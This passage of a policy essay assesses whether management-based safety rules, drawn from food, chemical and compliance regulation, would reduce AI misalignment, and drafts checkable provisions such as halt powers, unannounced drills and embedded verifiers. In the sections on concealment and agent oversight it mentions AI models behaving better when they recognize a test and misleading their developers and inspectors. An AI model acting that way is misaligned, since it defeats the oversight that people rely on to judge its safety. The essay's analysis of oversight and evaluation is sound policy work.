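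In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. If the department chose plants it already suspected of problems, the rates across all plants were lower, but they would have to be far lower for most plants to have been in good order.

So contamination fell even though a large share of companies were apparently breaking the rule. Perhaps an incomplete plan is still much better than none, since a plant that overlooks one hazard may control five others. Or perhaps the *Salmonella* limits caused most of the drop. The available figures don't show which explanation is right. If incomplete plans help, an AI developer that can list only some of the ways its models might become misaligned should still have to list them. But if the limits caused most of the drop, requiring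 plans would do little about failures that nobody can yet measure.

### Process safety at chemical plants

Chemical accidents resemble the worst cases of misalignment more closely, because they are rare and can kill many people at once. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management rule in 1992 to address this danger. A company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical must analyze what could go wrong in each process and what would prevent it. It must also write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies, certify them every year and audit its own compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule in 1996 to protect people outside these plants.

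OSHA predicted that, in the sixth to tenth years, the rule would reduce the risk by 80% and prevent 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year. An organization that generally spoke for industry agreed.

Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process*, used accident data to examine whether required management systems had reduced harm. Companies' reports to the EPA for 1995 to 1999 showed no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. The European Union adopted its own requirement for safety management systems in 1996. Analyses of the European accident database found that the number of major accidents had stayed roughly constant and their average severity had not changed.

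The American data are a poor test of OSHA's prediction. They begin three years after the rule, so they would miss any immediate improvement, and they end near the start of the period in which OSHA expected the full benefit. There was also no comparison group of similar plants outside the rule. But if accidents had been falling toward an 80% reduction during those five years, the reports should have shown some decline.

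The more favorable figures are weak evidence. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved, and cite a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA adopted its rule halfway through that decade, so if the decline was steady, something else must have contributed to it.

Rosenthal and colleagues consider two explanations for the disappointing results. Either management systems affect accidents less than experts thought, or the rules failed to give companies systems that work. They favor the second and suspect that many companies, perhaps most, lacked an effective system. European officials had found that management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported accidents, which seems to support that explanation.

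That figure is less helpful than it looks, because investigators who search a wrecked plant for management failures will usually find some, but they might find just as many at a plant that never had an accident. The explanation that management failures caused the accidents is also hard to disprove if the only sign of an effective system is that no accident has happened. Rosenthal and colleagues recognize this difficulty and complain that neither the EU nor the EPA wrote requirements that would let anyone tell an effective system from an ineffective one before an accident.

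The proposed remedy uses a method from medicine. Researchers would give the same questionnaire about management to plants that had accidents and plants that did not, and see which answers differed between the two groups. They would then check whether those answers also predicted later accidents. If they did, inspectors could use the questionnaire to find dangerous plants before they had accidents. Nobody could yet build a reliable questionnaire for AI developers, because there are few developers and few severe accidents to learn from.

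The chemical rules may also have made some sites more dangerous. The Transportation Research Board describes 1998 research in which some smaller firms moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the regulatory threshold, and stored some of them unsafely.

By contrast, the EPA's Cluster Rule, adopted in 1998, directly targeted toxic releases from pulp and paper mills. The agency predicted that chloroform releases would fall by 99%. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009 and found that they fell by almost exactly that much. Other toxic air pollutants fell by less than the agency had predicted, and not always significantly.

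Regulators could measure chloroform and predict fairly well what would reduce it. They generally use management-based rules when they can do neither, so those rules start with harder problems, and the comparison doesn't show that direct rules are simply better. It does show that a government can predict results much more confidently when it understands the hazard. An AI regulator that promised an 80% reduction in misalignment risk would be in OSHA's position, without the understanding of the hazard that regulators had for the Cluster Rule.

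### How large the effect is overall

*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, covers many fields, including environmental protection, workplace safety, finance, health care and aviation. These systems help a company identify its legal duties, make someone responsible for each, track progress and correct failures. Firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but the effects were "rather modest". The review concludes that large organizations generally also need suitable attitudes among managers, a supportive culture and good information technology.

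A legal requirement could bring less benefit than such studies find. Many companies set up these systems by choice, and those that do may already be more careful than their competitors. The banks that American law forced to create risk committees after the financial crisis showed no detectable reduction in risk, which suggests that the structure does less for companies that did not want it.

Fewer violations may not mean less harm, either. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* that companies are good at measuring effort, such as training sessions and safety spending, but are less likely to report their most serious violations because doing so could make them liable. Staff may also tidy up before an inspector visits. Conversely, a company that starts looking hard for violations will find more of them and may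 appear to be getting worse.

Workplace safety has the same problem. The Transportation Research Board cites research on health and safety at work which concluded that a company's safety structures and procedures are an "imperfect measure" and do not in themselves show that anyone is safer. It adds that most firms had some kind of system before the law required one, so only improvements beyond what those systems achieved can be attributed to the rule. When the United States began requiring safety management systems on offshore drilling rigs after 2010, many contractors were international firms already working under similar rules abroad. The effect of California's requirement that frontier developers write safety frameworks is hard to measure for the same reason, since most of them already had one.

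The Transportation Research Board concludes, much as Coglianese and Nash do, that these rules appear to be associated with lower risk in some settings, but that systematic research on when they work is lacking. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the field is small. Coglianese sat on the committee, and Bennear helped review its draft.

More detailed requirements did not clearly produce better results. Massachusetts required little more than a reasonable effort, and most companies said they acted. The EPA's chemical rule specifies what written instructions must cover, from first startup to emergency shutdown, but accident figures hardly changed. The kind of hazard probably affected the results more than the level of detail did.

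### Whether the results carry over to misalignment

The table compares misalignment with the three hazards on four points that should affect how well a management rule works.

| | Toxic releases | Food contamination | Chemical accidents | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm frequent enough to measure? | Yes | Yes | Not for disasters | For minor failures only |
| Were effective controls already known? | Often | Mostly | Mostly | For some familiar failures |
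| Can the hazard conceal itself? | No | No | No | Possibly |
| How many sites or firms must inspectors cover? | Thousands | Roughly 5,000 meat and poultry plants, plus seafood and others | More than 25,000 | Five to ten US frontier developers |
| What happened under the rule? | Larger falls than elsewhere | Falls, with no comparison group | No clear fall | Too early to tell |

Frequency counts against AI regulation. Suppose that without any rule, AI developers would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average, and that a rule cuts this rate in half. If catastrophes strike independently, the chances of getting through ten years without one are

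$$e^{-1} \approx 0.37 \text{ without the rule} \qquad e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61 \text{ with it}$$

A decade without a major accident would be fairly likely whether or not safety rules worked, so a legislature could learn very little from one. For example, accident data had not shown the weakness in US offshore drilling rules, and many observers thought the rules were working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers.

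Minor AI failures, such as agents visiting websites without permission, are common enough to count. After Deepwater Horizon, the US offshore regulator helped set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, and an AI regulator could do the same. Near-miss counts can show whether a company is improving, but the Transportation Research Board warns that they may not correlate with disasters closely enough to serve as legal limits.

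AI also compares poorly with other industries because nobody knows how to control the failures that matter most. A meat plant can rely on cooking and refrigeration, and a factory can often find a less toxic chemical, but an AI developer would have to invent a remedy for a failure that nobody has characterized. The chemical industry's record is discouraging because engineers already understood many of the dangers, yet the figures showed no clear improvement. Known controls seem to help, but regulators can't assume that companies will use them well.

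Concealment is the most serious difference. A food company can falsify its records, but bacteria grow the same way whether or not an inspector is present, whereas an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Both the company and the model could then do the tidying-up that van Rooij and Rorie describe, and the model could mislead an honest company as well as its inspector. None of the studies above tested a management rule against a hazard of this kind, so even the favorable ones provide little evidence about whether such a rule would work.

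AI would be easier to regulate in one respect, because it has few developers. A regulator with a hundred specialists could assign ten to each of ten developers, whereas the same staff enforcing the chemical safety rule would have 250 sites per specialist. With so few companies, a regulator could also approve plans before they take effect, as Canada does for its fish processors. Britain and Norway require offshore operators to show that their safety plans rest on rigorous analysis before work begins. Their regulators keep large technical staffs, who help strengthen the plans and then check that companies follow them by visiting rigs for extended periods or working inside the operators' control centers.

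This advantage is limited, since meat inspectors were present in every plant and still could not judge the plans. Ten specialists at each developer would help only if they understood how models go wrong, and the government would have to compete with developers to hire them from a small group of researchers. American pipeline and offshore regulators have had trouble hiring technical staff. The pipeline agency reviews plans only after they are in use, while the offshore agency relies on outside auditors, who visit within two years and every three years after that.

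Having so few companies also makes it harder to find out whether a rule works. Bennear could compare thousands of plants that were covered by a rule with thousands that were not. The leading AI developers could all be covered, since they sell in the same markets and come under many of the same laws, leaving no comparison group. A legislature could still compare results before and after a rule if it required developers to report minor failures in a standard way for about a year before the main duties began. Without that baseline, it would have little more evidence than the Massachusetts officials, who at least had figures in tons.

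## Why do some requirements produce only paperwork?

Some firms under management rules changed how they worked, while others wrote a plan and carried on as before. A firm has a reason to write a plan and not carry it out if writing it costs less than the penalty for having none, but carrying it out costs more than the penalty for ignoring it.

### The price of planning and the price of acting

Coglianese and Lazer model this as a two-stage choice. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs $C_p$. If it refuses, it faces an expected penalty of $P_1$, the fine multiplied by the chance that the government catches the firm and imposes it. A firm that has planned then decides whether to carry out the plan. Doing so brings a payoff of $M$, which is negative if the safety measure costs the firm more than the firm gains from it. If the firm does not carry out the plan, it faces a different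 expected penalty, $P_2$.

| Choice | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Don't plan | $-P_1$ |
| Plan, then shelve the plan | $-C_p - P_2$ |
| Plan, then carry it out | $M - C_p$ |

Suppose a hazard analysis would cost an AI developer $2 million, and the developer already knows the analysis will recommend delaying a release, at a net loss of $50 million. Then $C_p = 2$ and $M = -50$. These figures and the penalties below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

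| Expected penalties | Don't plan | Plan and shelve | Plan and act | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1 = 15$, $P_2 = 10$ | −15 | −12 | −52 | Plans, then shelves the plan |
| $P_1 = 15$, $P_2 = 60$ | −15 | −62 | −52 | Doesn't plan |
| $P_1 = 60$, $P_2 = 60$ | −60 | −62 | −52 | Plans and delays the release |

With the first pair of penalties, the law produces paperwork. A legislature that noticed the shelved plans might respond by raising only the penalty for shelving them, which gives the second pair. The developer then stops analyzing its hazards, because an analysis could only get it into trouble. It delays the release only if both penalties are high enough:

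$$P_2 > -M = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_1 > C_p - M = 52$$

In Coglianese and Lazer's own version, the firm doesn't know $M$ until it has planned, so it has to guess what it will find. They imagine a firm with a 10% chance of discovering something that would save it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to this firm on average, so it will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it will discover something useful only to the public, and that the regulator will make it spend $2 million on it. Planning is now worth minus $100,000 on average, so the firm doesn't plan, and the public loses even the improvements that the firm would have made for its own benefit. A developer deciding whether to run a long test for deception is in a similar position, because the test might reveal either a cheap repair or a reason to hold back the company's best model.

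California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a fiftieth of what the example requires even if the state caught every breach. Europe's maximum for a company with $5 billion in revenue is $150 million, which would be enough if the company thought it had at least a 35% chance of paying the full amount.

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law could fine them, so fines can't be the only reason they plan. Customers, employees and investors expect a published policy and would trust a company less without one, but they can rarely see whether the company follows it. Their pressure therefore works like a high $P_1$ and a low $P_2$, which leads a company to write a plan and then shelve it.

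Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often need pushing both to plan and to carry out the plan, which is also the hardest case for a regulator. If a firm would willingly carry out any plan it made, an inspector would only have to check that it had put real effort into planning. Otherwise the regulator has to see the firm's data, understand it well enough to tell whether the plan suits the firm, and check what the firm did afterward.

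### Plans that find nothing

The penalty example leaves out a cheaper option. For $200,000, the developer could produce a document that lists only hazards with inexpensive controls. The document would satisfy the duty to plan, and because it would recommend nothing costly, there would be nothing to shelve. Suppose the developer would pay $60 million if the regulator recognized the document as a sham. The sham is still cheaper than an honest plan and a delayed release unless the chance of recognition, $q$, is very high:

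$$0.2 + 60q > 52 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q > 0.86$$

Few regulators could see through 86% of well-written shams, particularly in a field with so little accepted practice to compare them with.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) made a similar argument about American companies. In many areas of law, a company could reduce its liability by showing that it had an effective internal compliance program. The visible features of such a program are "easily mimicked", and courts find it hard to tell a real program from an imitation, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a program as a kind of insurance. As early as 1991, federal sentencing guidelines offered companies with effective programs up to 95% off their penalties, according to *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020).

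Krawiec found little evidence that these programs deterred misconduct, and a growing body of evidence that they did not. She assumed that most managers wanted their companies to obey the law. Coglianese and Nash's later review found modest benefits from some compliance systems, so her reading of the evidence now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. But her point about incentives doesn't depend on that reading. If the law rewards companies merely for having a program, careless companies will adopt one too.

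Companies often don't check whether their expensive compliance programs work. Garrett and Mitchell explain that a test might show that a program has failed, which would embarrass the people who run it and create a record that prosecutors or plaintiffs could use. Garrett and Mitchell looked at what the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, said publicly about compliance. Almost all described an extensive program, but few disclosed any systematic effort to measure its effects. Some may have run tests and kept the results private.

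The authorities don't always want companies to learn what works, either. The German engineering company Siemens paid more than $1.4 billion in bribes over more than a decade. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to violating American anti-bribery law and agreed to four years of supervision by outside monitors. When reporters later asked for the monitors' reports, the Department of Justice opposed the request, arguing in part that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective compliance program. A judge agreed that much of the material was exempt from disclosure. Siemens had a commercial reason to keep it secret, but it is hard to see why prosecutors would want to stop other companies from learning what prevents bribery.

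### Civil rights offices

A requirement can produce only paperwork even when companies aren't trying to cheat. If the law is vague, they may build a structure to show that they take it seriously. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing work by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that employers therefore had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

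Edelman (1992) used a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they created equal-opportunity offices and adopted written rules against discrimination. She argued that they did so mainly to have visible symbols of compliance, while managers kept wide latitude over what the offices did. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organization has the structures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. Her data showed how the structures spread but did not measure how much discrimination remained.

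Judges then began to rely on the symbols, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman and several colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more willing over time to treat an employer's policies and offices as signs of compliance, without looking closely at whether they worked. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) discusses this in the chapter "Legal Deference to Symbolic Compliance".

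The first half of this sequence has already happened in frontier AI, where developers invented safety frameworks and legislatures then required them. No court has yet had to decide whether merely having a safety framework or a board committee is evidence that a developer was careful. If courts decide that it is, a company's safety committee could become more useful for defending against lawsuits than for making decisions about models.

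### Which firms follow through

Some firms do keep their commitments, and *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examines which ones. The study covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a program that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel measured whether these facilities' compliance practices and results improved afterward.

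Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the rules before.

The finding about threats can fit the penalty model, in which higher penalties make firms act. A facility that promises to police itself to avoid an imminent fine achieves its aim as soon as it promises. Regular inspection raises $P_2$, the cost of doing nothing afterward. Alternatively, facilities that volunteered without a threat may have cared more about compliance to begin with, so the threat itself may have done no damage.

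These results have mixed implications for AI. A legally required framework is a commitment made under threat, and the developers that most need the rule are probably the least likely to honor it. But there are few enough large developers that a regulator could watch them all closely, so each would know that its competitors were being watched just as closely.

### Safety work and the safety of work

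Paperwork can also accumulate in a company that sincerely wants to be safe. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate two things people often assume go together. Safety work is activity meant mainly to manage safety, such as audits and training courses. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, although it may prevent some injuries. People do it partly to reassure colleagues, satisfy outsiders and show that the organization cares.

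The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists the four kinds of safety work distinguished in a paper it criticizes. The examples from AI are invented.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | What it might be at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that the organization values safety | The chief executive opens a staff meeting with a safety message |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | The company publishes its safety framework |
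| Administrative | Set rules and follow them | A researcher completes a risk form before a training run |
| Physical | Change the working environment | An engineer cuts the agents in an evaluation off from the internet |

Only the engineer directly changes what an agent can do. The risk form is useful if it leads someone to cancel the run, but a company can hold the meeting, publish the framework and file the form every time without anyone changing a run.

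For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed how safety staff spend their time. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and found it hard to do physical safety work within their organizations. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. An ethnography is good for showing how a job works, but it can't show how common the pattern is. Alignment researchers also differ from most safety staff, because many build and test safeguards themselves. A law that required a lot of reporting could make their jobs more like those in the study.

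A regulator that inspects management systems assumes that better systems will lead to safer work. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a discussion with Provan and Rae hosted by the Australian workplace safety regulator Comcare, asked inspectors what evidence they rely on when they apply this indirect pressure.

### Texas City

At BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, important parts of the required system existed only on paper. On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the equipment that released the liquid and vapor.

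BP's Texas City refinery was subject to both OSHA's process safety standard and the EPA's similar rule. Investigators found that it had violated numerous requirements of the two rules, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). A required study of the refinery's relief valves, which release dangerous pressure, was 12 years overdue, almost as long as OSHA's rule had existed. Managers had also failed to investigate earlier incidents properly, so they missed warnings that the rules were meant to make them notice.

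BP's own report emphasized that employees had not followed established procedures when they overfilled the tower, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put more weight on cost-cutting, pressure to keep producing and a failure to invest. Both accounts can be true. But after an accident, a company can use a written procedure to say that an employee ignored it, which draws attention away from whether managers had given that employee the time and working equipment to follow it.

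The refinery's problems stayed hidden even though BP frequently assessed risks at its refineries, because it concentrated on personal safety (injuries to individual workers) and paid much less attention to explosions and large leaks. Claims Journal (2007) reported the Board's finding that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits of these larger dangers. OSHA made much the same mistake. It chose sites to inspect largely by their injury rates, as EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported. Although the refinery had had several fatal accidents in 30 years, OSHA had inspected it only once under its process safety standard, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*.

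A company that judges its safety by minor injuries, which are frequent and easy to count, can neglect the risk of explosions, which are neither. An AI developer could make the same error by tracking how often its chatbot flatters users while neglecting what its agents do over several days on internal servers. The flattery rate would improve every quarter, and directors would conclude that the company had misalignment under control.

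One disaster can't show that the chemical rules were useless, because investigators don't study the refineries that didn't explode. The penalty model easily explains Texas City, though. With a single inspection, the refinery's managers had little reason to expect a penalty for an overdue study. OSHA fined BP about $21 million after the explosion, too late to influence decisions the company had made years before.

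### Whether AI rules become box-ticking

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that compliance with the EU's AI Act tends to become a "binary tick-box activity" because the Act specifies governance and oversight processes in such detail. A regulator can verify that a company tested a system, completed the documentation and reported its incidents without judging how well it did any of them. These steps make AI safer only if legislators correctly predicted which steps would prevent harm. Companies may have to follow procedures that don't suit their systems, while the rules don't cover risks that nobody anticipated when the Act passed in 2024.

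Their second argument is specific to AI agents. Oversight requires people who can see what a system is doing, understand it and intervene. Agents behave unpredictably and can't reliably explain their own reasoning, so a company might appoint overseers who never have enough information to intervene, and its governance would then be for show. Reed and colleagues also warn that a company may prefer not to discover a problem if it would find out too late to prevent harm but early enough to be responsible for it, much like the developer in the second row of the penalty table.

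Microsoft, which has to comply with the AI Act, funded the project behind the paper, though Reed and colleagues take responsibility for its views. Their argument is mostly legal analysis rather than observation, but they cite a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, of the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law. Ofcom found that many companies had left out important information about governance and had not made clear who was responsible for the assessment. The review also shows that a regulator can detect empty paperwork by reading what companies submit.

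The box-ticking argument applies best to the Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems. The Code of Practice for frontier developers is much less specific, using words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so the greater danger there is that companies will decide for themselves what counts as compliance, as Edelman described. Coglianese and Lazer recognize that a regulator can make requirements too vague or too specific. Inspectors can't enforce vague requirements consistently, and firms can exploit the ambiguity. Very specific requirements prevent a firm from adapting its controls to its own hazards. Making a rule more or less detailed therefore won't prevent paperwork by itself.

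A yes-or-no question can still be useful if it is about what the company did, such as "Did the company pause the run within 30 minutes of the alert?" A yes to "Does the company have an incident policy?" shows only that a policy exists.

### What a paper structure can still do

Even a structure that begins as a symbol can gain some force, because it may give an employee a duty to cite and a reason to attend meetings. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested structures much like those Edelman had studied. They combined federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of those workplaces' employment practices. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, through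 a plan, a committee or dedicated staff, produced the broadest gains. Training also worked better where someone had this responsibility.

Employers more committed to diversifying their management may also have been more likely to make someone responsible for it, so the structures might not explain all of the improvement. Still, this is evidence that some offices and committees have an effect, and it suggests that a named safety officer would do more than another training course. But employers could measure diversity by counting their managers, and a safety officer has no comparable measure of misalignment.

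Paperwork requirements also make failures easier to prove. A rule required the relief-valve study at Texas City, so investigators could say it was 12 years overdue. Without the rule, they would have had to argue that a prudent refinery would have done the study, and BP could have disagreed. If a rule required AI developers to get a safety officer's approval, a missing approval would be just as easy to prove.

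Garrett and Mitchell warn that the same evidence can discourage a company from keeping honest records, while Edelman's court cases show that judges can instead read it as a sign of good conduct. Whether records expose or protect a company depends largely on what a court asks to see. A company that never used its escalation procedure can still produce a copy if a judge asks whether it had one, but the unused procedure becomes evidence against the company if the judge asks for the last twenty alerts and what happened to each.

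Finally, a neglected rule can gain force when a government starts to enforce it. In 2007, two years after the explosion, OSHA began a national program to inspect refineries under the same process safety standard. It didn't need a new law because the duties had been in law since 1992, though the inspections came too late for the people in the trailers. A weak AI law could be valuable for the same reason, since a legislature might find it much easier to fund inspections after an accident than to design a whole system of regulation in a hurry. But a rule won't necessarily grow stronger with age, since managers can also come to treat it as routine.

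### False assurance and lost time

Paperwork can make a company less safe, because people act on it. If it were merely useless, a legislature could reasonably require it in the hope that some companies would take it seriously.

Suppose that 20% of the models that come before a board committee are unsafe to release. A review passes 95% of the safe models, and because it mostly checks whether the file is complete, it also passes 80% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed is

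$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

The review has reduced the chance of danger from 20% to 17%, a small improvement if the directors understand how little they have learned. But if they would otherwise have asked hard questions about every doubtful model, and now approve anything with a completed file, the company will release more unsafe models than it did before the review. Legislators can make the same mistake on a larger scale by treating published frameworks as a reason to put off stricter rules.

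Required documents also take up the time of people who are hard to replace. If a developer has 40 alignment researchers and each spends 15% of the week on these documents, it loses the equivalent of six full-time researchers. Technical writers could help, but they can't decide which failure modes belong in the analysis or whether an experiment was convincing.

Careful companies may waste the most on these requirements. Krawiec points out that even an organization committed to obeying the law has to add the structures its industry considers standard, because a court may punish it harshly for lacking them when something goes wrong. She cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results or outright failure. A frontier developer with good monitoring and a powerful safety officer might likewise have to add a second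 committee and a longer annual report, mainly because its competitors have them.

A documentation requirement wastes less time when researchers would have wanted the document anyway. For example, a record of failed experiments, written during the work, can save a colleague from repeating them. But if a researcher writes a summary a year later for an auditor who will check only that it exists, nobody learns anything new from it and the researcher has less time for the next experiment.

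## How could a requirement be written so that a developer can fail it?

Suppose a bill contains the clause "The developer shall maintain an adequately resourced safety function." Like similar wording in the European Code, the clause gives no number, so a company with three safety researchers and one with two hundred can both claim to comply. Almost nothing either company did on a given day would clearly break the rule.

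A developer can fail the clause only if the clause describes events that an outsider can check. The rewrite below does this one provision at a time, and each provision has a drawback.

### Someone who can stop the work

> The developer shall appoint a safety officer, who may halt any training run, internal use or release of a covered model. Only the board's safety committee may lift a halt.

With this wording, a chief executive who restarts a halted run breaks the law even if the model was harmless. The provision also covers training and internal use, which OpenAI's agreement with the state attorneys general does not expressly cover. But one employee's mistake can cost the company a great deal, so the company will be tempted to appoint someone who seldom objects. Letting the committee control that person's appointment, pay and dismissal would help, though directors also want products released.

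> From the start of training, the officer and her staff shall have the same access to models, logs, alerts and incident records as the people who build the model.

Requiring "the same access" works better than listing documents because the requirement stays current when the company changes its tools. An inspector can check it by comparing two sets of account permissions. It reduces security somewhat, since a thief could use any of the extra accounts, and it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the logs.

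> If the officer objects, the work stops within 30 minutes. A covered training run or release may not begin until she has approved it in writing, with reasons.

Disagreement now delays the work even when the model is harmless, as it can when a board committee has to vote before a release. Some work is also dangerous to interrupt, such as an AI agent's repair of a security flaw, so the law would need an exception for urgent protective work. Companies would try to claim the exception for ordinary projects. A legislature could limit each use to 24 hours and require the company to report it to the regulator.

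### Drills

> The developer shall log every severe alert, objection and override as it happens. In at least nine of ten unannounced drills a year, a planted warning shall reach the officer or her deputy and the affected work shall stop, both within 30 minutes.

For a drill, an outside tester might insert a false record showing that an agent in a training run had reached a forbidden website. Only the tester and one or two senior insiders would know about the drill, and the insiders would make sure that nothing important broke. The tester would note when the on-call responder opened the alert, when the officer heard of it and when the run stopped. Afterward the tester would label the false record so that it couldn't mislead a later investigation. Other drills could begin with a message from a worried engineer or an email from a supposed victim to the company's public inbox, with a longer deadline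 for the email.

Airports already test their screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check that screeners are paying attention, and undercover investigators try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015, leaked results showed that investigators had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports. Those airports had machines, trained staff and written procedures, so an inspector who checked only for these would have passed the checkpoints.

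Covert government testing of AI products also has a precedent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without their developers' knowledge. The office looked for misuse that any customer could attempt. But a drill inside a developer needs access to internal systems, which an unwilling company would grant only if the law required it.

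If a company responds properly to a share $p$ of warnings, its chance of passing at least nine of ten independent drills is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^{10} + 10(1-p)\,p^{9}$$

A company that handles 95% of warnings properly passes the test about 91% of the time, while one that handles 60% passes about 5% of the time. The test separates them well, but the better company would still fail about one year in twelve through bad luck. A first failure should therefore lead to more drills before any large fine.

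Firms will train for the drills, and much of that training is desirable, because staff who can't tell a drill from a real alert have to treat every alert as real. Frequent drills may also help people notice rare events. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

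Staff may learn to respond quickly to planted warnings but remain slow to respond to anything else. Testers would have to keep changing the scenarios, for example by copying near misses at other developers. Managers who accept a half-hour pause, which costs little, might also still refuse an expensive one. To find out, the tester would sometimes have to let a drill stop a major run for several hours, which would cost the company money. Even then, a drill can't show whether the company would detect a model that hides its aims, because the tester supplies the warning.

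### Outsiders inside the company

> A verifier licensed and assigned by the state shall run the drills with the same access as the officer and give the regulator its unredacted findings.

California has part of the system this would need. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, described by Mondaq. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI rules to register. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past year. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organizations, for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risk.

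Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 encourages one by making an audit under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case when someone sues a company over harm from its model. That might persuade careful companies to invite scrutiny, but careless ones might buy the least demanding audit available, much as employers set up offices that judges later accepted as signs of compliance with civil rights law.

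California Governor Newsom then sped up the implementation of both laws with *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 18, 2026). It sets deadlines of May 1, 2027, for the criteria that verification organizations must meet and December 1, 2027, for the auditor registry. It also asks officials to study placing verifiers permanently inside large developers.

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes their recommendations, which include state baseline standards and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. State officials might assign evaluations themselves instead of letting companies hire their own auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*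 adds that verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings. None of this was law in early December 2026, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

Having the state assign evaluators matters because evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

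Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun admitting outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026 both pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The arrangements so far differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood Research, July 21 to August 11 | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
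| Anthropic with Accenture, announced in September | Still unsettled when announced | Still unsettled when announced |
| Anthropic with METR, from October | "Employee-like" access for a team | METR publishes the results of its risk assessments |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, four months from November | Six people, selected models and training records, pre-approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

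CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already ran a joint business group.

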